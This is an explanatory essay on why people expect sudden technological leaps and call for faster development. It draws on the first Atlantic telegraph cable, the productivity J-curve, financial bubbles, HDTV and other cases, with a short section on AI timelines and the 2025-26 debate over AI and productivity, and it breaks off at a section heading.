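# Expectations of sudden technological leaps and calls to accelerate

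## What counts as a technological leap, and what is a call for acceleration?

A technological leap is an improvement in a technology that comes much faster than earlier progress suggested. Investors, engineers and governments have expected leaps from many technologies, from undersea telegraphy in the 1850s to artificial intelligence (AI) today. Those who expect a leap often argue for developing the technology faster, and they often do so when large investments have so far produced little. But some people who expect a leap want to slow development, and some who expect only gradual improvement want to speed it up.

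The word "sudden" causes some of the confusion because people use it to mean several different things. The first transatlantic telegraph cables help distinguish these meanings, because within ten years the project failed repeatedly, partly succeeded for a month, was nearly abandoned and finally produced a lasting line.

### The Atlantic telegraph

In the 1850s, even the most urgent news from England took about ten days to reach New York by steamship. In 1856 Cyrus Field, an American who had made a fortune in paper, and John Watkins Brett, whose company had laid the first cable across the English Channel, founded the Atlantic Telegraph Company in London to lay nearly 2,000 miles of cable from Ireland to Newfoundland. *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* (Hunt, 2020) describes a hurried start. The founders raised £350,000, most of it within weeks and much of it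 from Liverpool merchants who wanted earlier news of American cotton prices. Their prospectus forecast a return of over 40 per cent a year and promised a working line by the following summer, ten months away. A committee of three, none of them a cable engineer, chose the design in ten days and called for no electrical tests. Brett later admitted that the company had needed the early date to attract investors, and that the rush had caused many of its later troubles.

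The cable broke twice in August 1857 and three times in June 1858. After the June failures the directors split. William Brown, a Liverpool banker, wanted to sell the remaining cable and wind up the company. Others wanted to wait a year. Field, Brett and two more directors, one of them the physicist William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin), wanted to try again at once. They argued that the cable would not survive another winter in storage and that the British and American navies would probably not lend their ships for a third summer. They won the vote, and on 5 August 1858, to general surprise, the ships landed both ends of the cable. Shares with a face value of £1,000, which had fallen to £300 after the June breaks, rose overnight from £340 to over £900.

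The cable's insulation was already failing. Henry Field, Cyrus Field's brother, counts 400 messages in *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*, sent in the four weeks before the line went dead, most of them between the operators about their instruments. A few were valuable. The British government, for example, used the cable to stop two regiments in Canada from sailing, which saved it about £50,000. But the public had celebrated too early and felt foolish, and some newspapers suggested that the cable had been a hoax.

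Money was hard to find for the next five years. The British government had given an unconditional guarantee to a company laying a cable down the Red Sea, and had to pay when that cable failed. It now offered the Atlantic company a guaranteed 8 per cent on £600,000 of new capital, but only if the cable worked. Cyrus Field went from city to city in America to raise money. His brother recalls that Boston's leading merchants passed resolutions praising the project, but none of them subscribed.

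Field and Peter Cooper, one of his backers, made the case for persisting at a meeting at the New York Chamber of Commerce in March 1863, according to minutes reprinted on the website History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications. Field told the merchants that 44 undersea cables were in daily use, so the 1858 failure did not show that cables in general were unworkable. Engineers had since learned that copper from different mines varied greatly in how well it carried signals, and manufacturers now tested their cable under pressure. Cooper argued that English merchants bought grain from Odessa rather than America because they could learn the Odessa price by telegraph, and that quicker messages would prevent quarrels between governments. Field also forecast a net income of £413,000 a year, enough for a return of 40 per cent, the same figure that had attracted investors in 1856. The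 cable would earn that much only if customers filled the line for sixteen hours a day, 300 days a year, at half a crown a word.

The people who finally paid knew the business or were very rich. In 1864 Thomas Brassey, one of the richest capitalists in Britain, and John Pender, a Member of Parliament from Manchester, formed a new company with the leading cable manufacturers. It took £315,000 of the £600,000 in shares and £100,000 in bonds. Their first cable broke in 1865 with more than a thousand miles laid, but the next one, laid in July 1866, lasted.

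In *Discontinuous progress in history*, a survey of jumps in dozens of technologies by the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2020) attributes most of the eight-year delay between the two working cables to lack of support. She suggests that Cyrus Field's persistence alone may have moved the date by years. She relies on Wikipedia's account for both points. But the delay was useful, because a government committee ran a long series of experiments on cable design from 1859 to 1861, and the manufacturers of the 1865 cable used nearly three times as much copper per mile as their predecessors. A second attempt in 1859 with the old methods might well have produced another cable that failed, so it is hard to count the investors' retreat as pure loss.

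### Four meanings of "sudden"

The simplest meaning of a technological leap is a jump in one measure of progress. Researchers call this a discontinuity and measure its size in the years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same gain. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures how fast a 140-character message could cross the ocean, and finds that the 1858 cable equalled 2,085 years of earlier progress and the 1866 cable another 1,335. These numbers are so large partly because ships had been getting faster so slowly; the same gain after a period of quick progress would count for fewer years. The 1866 figure is smaller although the second cable was far better, presumably because the 1858 cable had by then become part of the trend. A graph of records also never falls, so it doesn't show that everyone went back to sending letters by ship for the eight years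 between the cables.

The choice of a short message matters a great deal because a long undersea cable carries signals slowly. The cable stores electric charge, so a sharp pulse at one end arrives late and smeared out at the other, and the operator has to wait before sending the next. Thomson had argued that for a wire of a given thickness, this delay grows with the square of the length. The Atlantic cable was more than six times as long as any before it, so by his rule the delay would be more than 36 times as great. He knew that a thicker wire would help but would probably cost more than the company could raise. Because the wire was thin and its insulation was damaged, the operators had to send slowly and repeat themselves.

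Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster than the cable for any message over about 1,400 words. She bases this on Queen Victoria's greeting of about 98 words, which took sixteen hours, but Hunt points out that a repair crew had interrupted it partway, so the real sending time was much shorter. President Buchanan's reply may be a better guide. Its 149 words took ten hours, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), a blog post on the cable. At that rate the break-even point rises to roughly 3,400 words, so a long commercial report still gained nothing. By 1863 the company was asking manufacturers for a cable that could carry eight words a minute, fast enough to send 1,400 words in about three hours.

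The leap disappears on a broader measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the amount of information a system can carry by the distance it can carry it, and finds no jump of more than ten years of progress between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts has since warned of uncorrected errors in that work, but expects the conclusion to hold. The same cable can therefore be correctly described as two thousand years of progress in a day or as part of a smooth curve, depending on the measure.

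"Sudden" can also mean a lasting change in growth rate, rapid adoption, or rapid economic effect. The invented numbers below show how the four meanings differ when a new technology arrives in year 3.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, with a jump | 10 | 11 | 12 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| Performance, with faster growth | 10 | 11 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
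| Adoption (% of possible users) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 35 | 70 | 90 |
| Economic output (index) | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 115 | 122 |

On a graph, the jump is a steep rise between two parallel slopes. Performance goes from 12 to 32 in one year, which would have taken twenty years at the old pace of one point a year, and then the old pace resumes. Faster growth appears as a bend in the line. No single year brings more than four years' worth of progress at the old pace, so someone looking for sudden jumps might miss it, but if both lines continue, faster growth overtakes the jump in year 9. Adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat as the technology runs out of new users. Output stays on its old straight line until year 5, then turns upward. Measured productivity can even dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

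The telegraph of 1858 was sudden in the first sense and hardly in any other. Nobody adopted it, because the line failed before the company opened it to private business. AI Impacts lists the next better cables only some thirty and sixty years after 1866, which looks more like one jump followed by a long plateau than a bend in growth. The economic effects are harder to date. Two months after the 1866 landing, The Nation's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Will Concentrate Money and Power* forecast a world of industrial conglomerates and managerial bureaucracy, and the editors who later reprinted it under that title think it got every particular right. Even if so, such firms took decades to spread. The share price did move overnight, but it reflected bets on economic effects that had not happened yet.

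### Timelines and takeoff speed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. In the debate over AI, "timelines" are estimates of when AGI will arrive, and "takeoff speed" is how fast AI then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Expecting AGI soon and expecting a fast takeoff are separate beliefs, though people often assume that someone who holds the first also holds the second. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030, but thinks AI will need another twenty years to get far beyond human ability, has short timelines and expects a slow takeoff. Another who expects AGI in 2060, and thinks the same progress will take one year, has longer timelines but expects a more sudden change. A forecaster could also expect early AGI and a fast takeoff, or late AGI and a slow one. The two beliefs raise different worries, because short timelines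 leave little time to prepare before AGI and a fast takeoff leaves little time to correct mistakes after it.

The transatlantic cable is a rough parallel. Cyrus Field promised a working line in 1857 and got a lasting one in 1866, so his timeline was badly wrong. But he was right that the change would be abrupt. By Grace's account, less than a day seems to have passed between the cable ship's arrival in port and the first telegrams.

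### Calls for acceleration

A call for acceleration is a public argument for developing a technology faster than would otherwise happen, through more money, fewer rules or less caution. A forecast alone, such as a prediction that a cable will be working by next summer, is not a call for acceleration. The founders of the Atlantic company went further in their prospectus when they wrote that the cable's "proved practicability renders its accomplishment a duty". They had not proved that the cable was practicable, but the step from "it can be done" to "we must do it now" is typical. Field's speech in New York was a call for more money. The ten-month timetable of 1856 amounted to a call for less caution, which harmed the company.

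Investors call for acceleration when their stake is worth little unless somebody finishes the project. Firms also call for it, especially those that sell the equipment, and what they stand to lose is better evidence of their belief than any speech. In 1862, for example, the cable manufacturer Glass, Elliot & Co. offered to lay the Atlantic cable at cost, to invest £25,000 of its own money, and to take its profit in shares that it would receive only for the months in which the cable worked.

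Governments call for speed when they see a danger in delay. After the Trent affair, a diplomatic quarrel that nearly brought Britain and the United States to war during the American Civil War, the American government offered to join Britain in promoting a transatlantic telegraph cable, and The Times of London blamed the near-war on the lack of one. Scientific fields call for speed when they argue that success is close enough to justify a large programme. In July 1863 eight members of the British government's committee of experts signed a statement that a well-made cable had every prospect of success. The statement was useful to the cable company, whose secretary was one of the eight. Political movements also call for speed, though they have no real counterpart in the cable story. A recent example is effective accelerationism, which grew up online among technology workers in the 2020s and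 favours faster technological progress, especially in AI.

People who see the same poor results may disagree about what to do next. After the failures of June 1858, some directors of one cable company wanted to quit, some wanted to wait, and others wanted to sail again immediately. The merchants of Boston did not invest, but within two years the cable makers had put in more than half the capital. The project had produced no interim returns (what an investment earns before the expected leap arrives) for any of them, so returns alone cannot explain why they responded differently. The puzzle is why spending without visible results sometimes leads people to demand more speed and sometimes leads them to withdraw.

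## Why does heavy early investment often show so little?

The first Atlantic cable earned its investors nothing because it broke. The slow returns from electric motors and computers are harder to explain, because both worked from the start. Firms spent heavily on them, yet for decades economists could barely detect their effect in figures for productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and equipment. Each is a general-purpose technology, meaning that firms use it across most of the economy but need many further inventions to profit from it. Those inventions take money and working time before they bring a return, so recorded productivity can fall while the technology is spreading.

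### From the dynamo to the computer

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not pass half until about 1920.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines. It turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine, so owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them near the shafts. Many early buyers of electricity put a large motor where the steam engine had been, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. The big gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, stop one without stopping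 the others, and put everything in a cheap single-storey building. But that required a new building and engineers who knew how to design it, so an owner whose steam-driven mill still made money had good reason to wait until the mill wore out.

Productivity in American manufacturing grew much faster in the 1920s, and David found that the growth in electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. Many other things also changed in that decade, so the share that electricity caused is uncertain. But the timing fits the rebuilding of factories much better than the arrival of electric power.

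David had computers in mind. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth did eventually improve, but then it slowed. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) puts growth in US total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and equipment cannot explain, at 1.63 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 0.40 per cent a year from 2005 to 2017. If computers caused the faster growth, the gain took decades to arrive and lasted about ten years.

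### Building the missing parts

David's story explains why productivity gains are delayed, but not why productivity could fall. Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg showed how it could in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1994). In their model, a new general-purpose technology is better than the old one but useless without components made specially for it, as electric power was without small motors. When the new technology appears, some workers leave production to develop those components. The remaining workers still use the old technology, so they produce fewer goods in total.

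Suppose 100 workers each make one unit of goods, and ten of them leave to develop components for a new technology. Output drops to 90 units. Each new component makes the new technology a little more productive, until it overtakes the old one. Producers then switch and output rises. Developing more components becomes less worthwhile, so workers gradually return to production. The next general-purpose technology starts the cycle again.

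The model does not fully fit the history that inspired it. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt objected in 1998 that its slump begins as soon as the technology appears, whereas electricity and computers had existed for decades before anyone noticed an effect on the whole economy. They also doubted that research and development employs enough people for a shift of labour into it to cause a large slump. Both objections are weaker if the missing parts include new habits, skills and ways of organising work, since ordinary employees spend far more time on those than researchers spend on inventions.

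Brynjolfsson and his co-authors start from that kind of work. They use the term "productivity J-curve" for a dip and later rise in measured productivity caused by intangible investment, which is spending on reorganisation, training, software and new processes that national accounts largely omit. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's slump the economy really does make fewer goods, whereas in the J-curve firms are also making something valuable that statisticians don't count.

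Take a firm that can produce 100 units of goods. For one year it diverts 5 units' worth of effort to retraining its staff and redesigning its work.

| | Before | During the project | Afterwards, if it works | Afterwards, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 95 | 105 | 100 |
| Uncounted investment | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Counted labour and equipment | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded productivity | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

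During the project the firm is as efficient as before, because it makes 95 units of goods and 5 of new know-how, which still total 100. Its recorded productivity falls because statisticians count only the goods. If the project works, the firm then makes 105 units from the same counted inputs. Recorded productivity is now too high, because statisticians attribute all 5 extra units to higher productivity, although part of the gain is the return on know-how they never counted as an asset.

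For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error in measured productivity growth as a formula. For one type of equipment it is:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (gI − gK)

Here z is the price of a unit of equipment and λ is what that unit is worth to the firm once installed and working. If a computer costs $1,000 and adds $3,000 to the value of the firm, λ/z is 3, and the firm has presumably put $2,000 of uncounted effort into making the computer useful. The next term, zI/Y, is counted investment as a share of output. The last bracket is the growth rate of that investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock. With several types of equipment, the total error is the sum of the errors for each type.

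Suppose λ/z is 3 and counted investment is 2 per cent of output. If investment grows by 15 per cent a year and the capital stock by 5 per cent, the formula gives 2 × 0.02 × 0.10, so official figures understate productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points a year. Later, when investment grows by 3 per cent and the capital stock by 8 per cent, the figures overstate it by 0.2 points. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate.

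Large hidden investment causes a dip only if it is also growing quickly. Research and development spending is estimated to have large hidden assets attached to it, but it has grown steadily for so long that the correction is close to zero. Software spending grew much faster than capital as a whole, so its correction is large.

### How large is the hidden investment?

Nobody records these assets, but their value can be inferred from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its buildings and equipment would cost to replace, the difference may be the value of its uncounted know-how. In a comparison of companies with different amounts of research capital, each dollar of that capital went with roughly two to three dollars of market value.

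Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had no comparable company data for software and computers, so in the 2018 draft of *The Productivity J-Curve* they assumed a figure of ten dollars. An older study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang had found almost twelve, with a margin of error from about four to twenty. The published version (2021) estimates that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official figure, after correcting for intangibles tied to computer hardware and software. The draft's estimate was 22 per cent, with research and development included.

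A correction of that size doesn't explain why growth has been so disappointing, because it makes the slowdown larger. In the draft, adjusted productivity grew by 2.53 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 0.85 per cent from 2005 to 2017. Both figures are higher than the official ones, but the drop between them is 1.68 percentage points, compared with 1.23 in the official figures. The correction doesn't help much with Solow's puzzle either. According to the draft, the gap between measured and corrected productivity became noticeable only in the 1990s, after his remark. Perhaps firms in 1987 did not own enough computers for the effect to show in national figures.

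*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, spring 2026) repeated the exercise with listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States from 2006 to 2020. It found that official figures understated annual US productivity growth by up to 1.6 percentage points, a peak reached in 2019, and that software accounted for most of the error. The error was much smaller in the other countries. In Germany and Britain the part due to software stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period. The paper's main explanation is that European and Japanese firms depend on software that American firms spend heavily to develop. A smaller reason is that they have been more reluctant than American firms to pay for reorganisation. If the estimates are right, the productivity gap with America is wider than official figures show.

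But the data show more of the dip than of the rise. The US figures are still below the corrected ones at the end of the period, and only Britain has something like a complete J, though a small one. The method also relies on stock market valuations. When investors value an asset above its cost, Bounfour and colleagues count the difference as hidden investment, but when investors value it below cost, as with software in France, they treat the result as an anomaly and substitute the average for all five countries. They say that assuming no hidden investment in those cases would not change their conclusions. But American technology shares rose enormously in the 2010s, and if some of that rise was only investor enthusiasm, the method would have counted it as capital.

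### Where the financial bubble fits

Carlota Perez, a historian of technology and finance, thinks that enthusiasm of this kind is a regular part of technological revolutions. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she divides each revolution into two periods. In the installation period, financiers invest heavily in new companies and infrastructure, and the gains are narrow and uneven. In the deployment period, businesses and governments adapt to the technology and its benefits spread. In her account, installation ends with a bubble, followed by a crash and a few difficult years before deployment begins.

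This adds to the J-curve the possibility that the people who pay for installation won't be the ones who profit from it. Shareholders can lose everything on a railway that still benefits the economy by carrying freight for a century.

The objection is that Perez chose the starting date of each revolution already knowing how it turned out. Her revolutions begin in 1771 with Richard Arkwright's cotton mill, in 1829 with the Rocket locomotive, in 1875 with Andrew Carnegie's steelworks, in 1908 with the Ford Model T and in 1971 with Intel's microprocessor. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay on accelerationism, puts her cycle at roughly fifty years, but the gaps between those dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. Other starting dates would be easy to defend, since Karl Benz had a working car in the 1880s and the transistor dates from 1947. The same essay finds the pattern again in cloud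 computing, smartphones and cryptocurrency, but only "if we squint a bit".

Perez's book appeared soon after the dot-com crash, which should have made 2000 the turning point of the digital revolution. When a much bigger financial crisis came in 2008, she described the two as a "double bubble" within a single transition. She may be right, but if her scheme can accommodate a second crash after it happens, it is not much use for predicting one. It also gives little guidance on AI. Perez has argued that AI belongs to the digital revolution that began in 1971, in which case the present boom comes decades after the bubble that should have ended installation. If AI is a revolution of its own, the bubble and the crash are presumably still ahead. Her scheme is more useful as a reminder that crashes and lasting benefits often go together than as a way to predict when they will happen.

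### Has AI reached the harvest?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the rise had begun. According to Fortune (2026), he estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. He said the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". He cited new jobs figures, in which government statisticians had cut their estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy grew at an estimated 3.7 per cent in the last quarter. *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes him calling this combination of high output and lower labour input "the hallmark of productivity growth".

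Both halves of that evidence are weak. The United States has nearly 160 million payroll jobs, so 403,000 fewer is a drop of about a quarter of one per cent, which could raise productivity growth by no more than about that much. The output figure was an early estimate. According to a later official release reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, business output outside farming, a narrower measure than the whole economy, grew at an annual rate of only 1.5 per cent in that quarter. In the same release, productivity growth for 2025 is 2.1 per cent, which is still well above 1.4 per cent but only about half the improvement Brynjolfsson claimed.

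Revisions have both raised and lowered estimates of productivity growth. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025 without changing output, which raised productivity growth and helped Brynjolfsson's case. In June it cut its estimate of annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent (Quartz, 2026). Mutikani reports in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that the latest figures, from 5 November, put growth from July to September at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, and that the bureau raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. Over the year to September, productivity grew by 2.1 per cent.

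A longer comparison makes it harder to credit AI with the faster growth in productivity. Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The pandemic distorts the 2.2 per cent average, but growth in 2025 and in the latest year has not exceeded it. The faster period also began three years before ChatGPT was released. Bounfour and colleagues attribute the faster growth to digitalisation in services, which would make it a delayed return on the software spending of the 2010s.

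Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was also unconvinced that AI had reached the national figures at all. In January Mutikani had reported other reasons for growth with little hiring, including trade and immigration policy and firms' uncertainty about how many staff they would need. According to an article excerpted on Slashdot, industries where more than a tenth of firms use AI were hiring recent graduates at about the same rate as other industries. The article also quoted Brynjolfsson's own warning that productivity figures are "famously volatile". In the same month as Brynjolfsson's article, Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said in *The AI Moment* (Daly, 2026) that AI's effect on productivity was still uncertain and that transformations take time.

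The harvest claim also doesn't fit well with the model behind it. In the formula, official figures start to overstate productivity growth only when investment grows more slowly than the capital stock. AI spending was still rising steeply in 2026, so the official figures should still understate it. AI may already be raising true productivity fast enough to outweigh the error. But the published figures measure output per hour, which also rises when workers have more equipment, while the model is about total factor productivity, which excludes that effect.

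Studies of individual firms can track the dip more closely. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and others, used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Plants that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, as expected during a reorganisation. The simplest estimate of the productivity loss was 1.33 percentage points, but correcting for the fact that firms choose whether to adopt raised it to about 60 points. Because the estimate changed so much, it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Older businesses had the largest losses, about a third of which came from abandoning management practices that had worked. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, provided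 they survived.

This is the best evidence for a J-curve inside firms, but it predates ChatGPT and covers machinery more than office work. Evidence on more recent use comes mainly from surveys. In *The state of AI in 2025*, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that only a minority of companies saw any effect of AI on their profits. Accountants treat most training and reorganisation as a running cost, which lowers profits even when a company is building something valuable, so the survey results don't show whether AI is helping.

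### Telling a dip from a dead end

In the table above, the successful project and the failed one have identical records until the project is over, which is the theory's weak point. A dip followed by a rise confirms the theory, but a dip alone fits equally well with a technology that will never yield a return. The theory also sets no deadline for the rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a generation of waiting for electrification and half a century of stagnant wages in industrial Britain, so enthusiasts can always argue for waiting another ten years.

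Share prices cannot reliably show in advance whether a technology is general-purpose. One suggested test is whether it generates significant intangible assets; if it doesn't, it does not count as general-purpose, at least for the time being. But the test infers those assets from market value, which assumes that investors price companies correctly, so a technology whose shares were in a bubble would also pass. In 1858, for example, the Atlantic cable company's shares soared on a cable that was already failing.

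Looking at new firms would be more useful. If AI disappoints because old companies have to unlearn habits, a company built around AI from the beginning should do well early, as a factory designed for electric motors could. If such companies do no better than their rivals, old habits are a poor explanation. The heavier losses among older manufacturers are consistent with old habits being the cause, but they show only that young firms suffer less, not that they gain.

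Adoption dates offer another check. If the early losses are temporary, the firms that started first should recover first, and those that reorganised most should dip furthest and then recover most. If the investment is a dead end, the firms that reorganised most would lose most and then give up. The growth of early adopters in McElheran's study is encouraging, but that result leaves out firms that closed. A fair test would have to count them, along with firms that tried AI and dropped it.

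The strictest test follows from the formula. When investment in AI slows, the hidden spending should stop lowering measured productivity, and the accumulated assets should start raising it. If productivity still had not risen several years after spending levelled off, it would be hard to believe that the money had built much. Investors can get that evidence only after they have spent most of the money.

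## Why would a lack of results lead to demands for more speed?

Investors who have waited years for a return can hurry the work, pause until they know more, or quit. Low interim returns make a project worth less, which can seem like a reason to spend less on it, but they also increase the benefit of finishing early. People who are already committed and can't easily sell may care mostly about that benefit.

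### What a year of delay costs

Take a project that costs 2 units a year to run. In year 10 a leap arrives, the running costs stop, and from then on the project pays 10 units a year. If extra effort brought the leap forward to year 9, only year 10 would change. In that year the investors would collect the payoff of 10, lose any interim returns, and save the running cost of 2. Money in ten years' time is worth less than money now, so they have to discount the gain:

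gain today = (yearly payoff − interim returns + yearly running cost) / (1 + discount rate)^10

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the divisor is about 2.6. The table compares a project that earns nothing before the leap with one that earns 6 a year.

| | No interim returns | Interim returns of 6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole project today | 26.3 | 63.1 |
| Gain from finishing one year earlier | 4.6 | 2.3 |

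Anyone choosing between the two projects would buy the one that already earns money. But the owners of the other project gain twice as much from speeding up by a year, so they have more reason to demand speed.

By the same arithmetic, the owners should pay no more than 4.6 today to finish a year earlier. They should also refuse to hurry if it lowers the chance of success by more than about eleven percentage points, because the expected loss would then exceed the gain from finishing sooner. The Atlantic cable's founders ignored that risk when they set their ten-month timetable. Moving a leap from year 3 to year 2 gains 9.0, while moving it from year 30 to year 29 gains only 0.7, so people who think a leap is close have far more reason to hurry.

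The weak point in the argument is the promised benefit, which nobody can check before the leap arrives. If promoters claim a benefit of 100 a year when the truth is 10, a year's delay appears to lose more than eight times as much as it does. Some promoters describe the benefit in lives rather than money. Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* quotes an American commerce official who told a conference in 2004 that halting nanotechnology would be unethical because the technology might feed the hungry and cure blindness. *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) reports that Rob Horsch, an executive at the seed company Monsanto, warned in 1997 that the world's inertia "will kill us for sure if we act too slowly". Delay would be terrible if the technology did everything its promoters hoped, but neither speaker could show that it would.

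### What ten empty years can teach

The calculation so far assumes that the leap will come. After a long run of failures, investors also have to ask whether a leap is possible.

Suppose there are 100 projects, half of which are pursuing something impossible. The other half have a constant hazard rate of success of 10 per cent a year, so their chance of succeeding soon is the same however long people have already waited. After ten years, about 32 of the 50 feasible projects have succeeded, leaving 68 projects, of which only 18 are feasible. Investors in one of those 68 should lower their belief that the leap is possible from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent. But if it is possible, the expected wait is still ten years, as it was at the start.

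So ten years without results are a good reason to doubt the project, but they don't show that success is due or that it has moved further away. The doubt also reduces the value of speed. Someone who gives the leap a 27 per cent chance should value the earlier finish in the table at about 1.2 instead of 4.6.

People who were nearly certain at the start lose much less confidence after the same failures. An enthusiast who began 99 per cent sure would still be 97 per cent sure after ten empty years. The doubters therefore tend to leave, and the people who remain see little reason to slow down. If they also believe that doubling the budget would double the hazard rate, they can expect to cut the remaining wait from ten years to five, so their demand for more money is consistent with their beliefs, though it may be wrong.

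In practice nobody knows the hazard rate. Suppose the leap is certainly possible, but the rate is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 5 per cent a year. The expected wait is initially 12.5 years. After ten years without success, the slow rate is much more likely, and the expected wait from then on is about 17 years. A lack of results should therefore make people more patient or more inclined to quit.

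Each failure shortens the expected wait if it rules out a possible solution. If exactly one of twenty designs will work and engineers test one a year in random order, the expected wait is 10.5 years at the start and 5.5 more years after ten failures. Cyrus Field made roughly this argument to New York merchants in 1863.

Visible milestones are much more informative than waiting for a single final result. Suppose a project must pass five stages, each taking two years on average, and an impossible project would never pass the first. The expected total is again ten years. If the project has passed no stage after ten years, someone who began 50 per cent confident that it was possible should now be less than 1 per cent confident. If it has passed four, the expected wait is only two years, and continuing looks sensible even though the project has earned nothing. But milestones help only if people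 agree on them beforehand, and promoters have strong reasons to change them later.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

Some pressure for speed comes from the way promoters raise money. Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that people in research and industry turn promises about a technology into requirements. A promoter says that a technology could solve some problem. Firms and governments then commit money and time, divide up the work and set targets. Once budgets and careers depend on those targets, a late result looks like a failure to do one's duty, and few people check whether the original claim was right.

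Audétat (2022) adds in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that results can fall far short of the promise as long as they persuade funders to pay for another round. According to Joly, promoters usually also claim urgency, often by warning that latecomers will find no room left in the market. Rivalry between firms or states makes that warning more persuasive.

Van Lente used the worldwide race for high-definition television (HDTV) to show how the promise of technology in general can drive a whole culture. The Japanese public broadcaster NHK began developing the first system in the late 1960s. By 1992, Japanese firms and the government may have spent as much as $1.3 billion on HDTV and related technologies, according to *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1992). Japan then had only eight hours of HDTV broadcasts a day, and a new set cost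 about $8,000. In 1986, Japan had asked for its production standard to become the world standard, but European governments refused and set up their own programme.

HDTV had begun as a way to improve the picture, but it was now a test of whether a country could compete in electronics. Much of the American writing on it was about industrial competitiveness, although Farrell and Shapiro doubted that television was more strategic than several other industries. But The Independent reported that few consumers thought the improvement was worth the extra cost, and that the technology was beginning to look like a "technocratic time-waster".

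The American authorities were the slowest to choose a standard, and the delay helped them by giving digital technology time to overtake the analogue kind that Japan had chosen (Carey, 2010). American regulators adopted a digital standard in 1996. Farrell and Shapiro had already suggested in 1992 that Japan might have won a "Pyrrhic victory". The Americans had earlier made the same mistake as Japan with colour television, where they were first and ended up with a worse picture than the later European systems. Anyone who treated the delay as a failure in 1990 would have been pushing the country towards the wrong technology.

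Joly and Le Renard describe a case in French nuclear energy that ended differently. French scientists returned from a 1954 visit to the United States convinced that the fast breeder, a reactor that can regenerate its own fuel, was the future. They promised almost inexhaustible energy. For twenty years they met their milestones, with a 24-megawatt experimental reactor in 1967 and a 250-megawatt one in 1974. The government approved a full-size reactor, Superphénix, in 1976. In 1980 President Giscard d'Estaing said that French uranium, burned in breeders, would be a reserve comparable to Saudi Arabia's.

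But officials concerned with costs had doubted since 1976 that a fleet of breeders would pay. They and the engineers postponed the fleet and redescribed Superphénix as an early prototype before it was complete, rather than cancelling the programme or demanding that it go faster. In 1994, after seven years of operation with several shutdowns, the government reclassified it as a research reactor. The promise kept the project going, but it didn't lead to haste once the people in charge of the money had lost confidence.

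The two cases from plant genetics suggest that promoters need grand claims less when a technology brings early gains. After the Second World War, French officials thought that modernising agriculture was urgent, but they set a modest goal for hybrid corn, which was to raise yields by a third in four years. Farmers could see the new plants at village contests, the first to adopt them made money, and their neighbours copied them. In the 1990s, promoters of genetically modified corn promised that it would feed the world and relieve poverty. When French farmers' groups and consumers objected, the promoters claimed that even more was at stake and insisted that there was no alternative, which provoked more opposition. Opponents eventually blocked the crop's cultivation in France.

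Joly and Le Renard chose their examples to illustrate different patterns, not as a systematic comparison. The examples show that a promise can create pressure for speed, but not how often it does. Audétat points out that the cycle does not always hold. Some fields deliver results and still lose their funding, while others raise money for years without the breakthrough they promised.

### When stopping means admitting a loss

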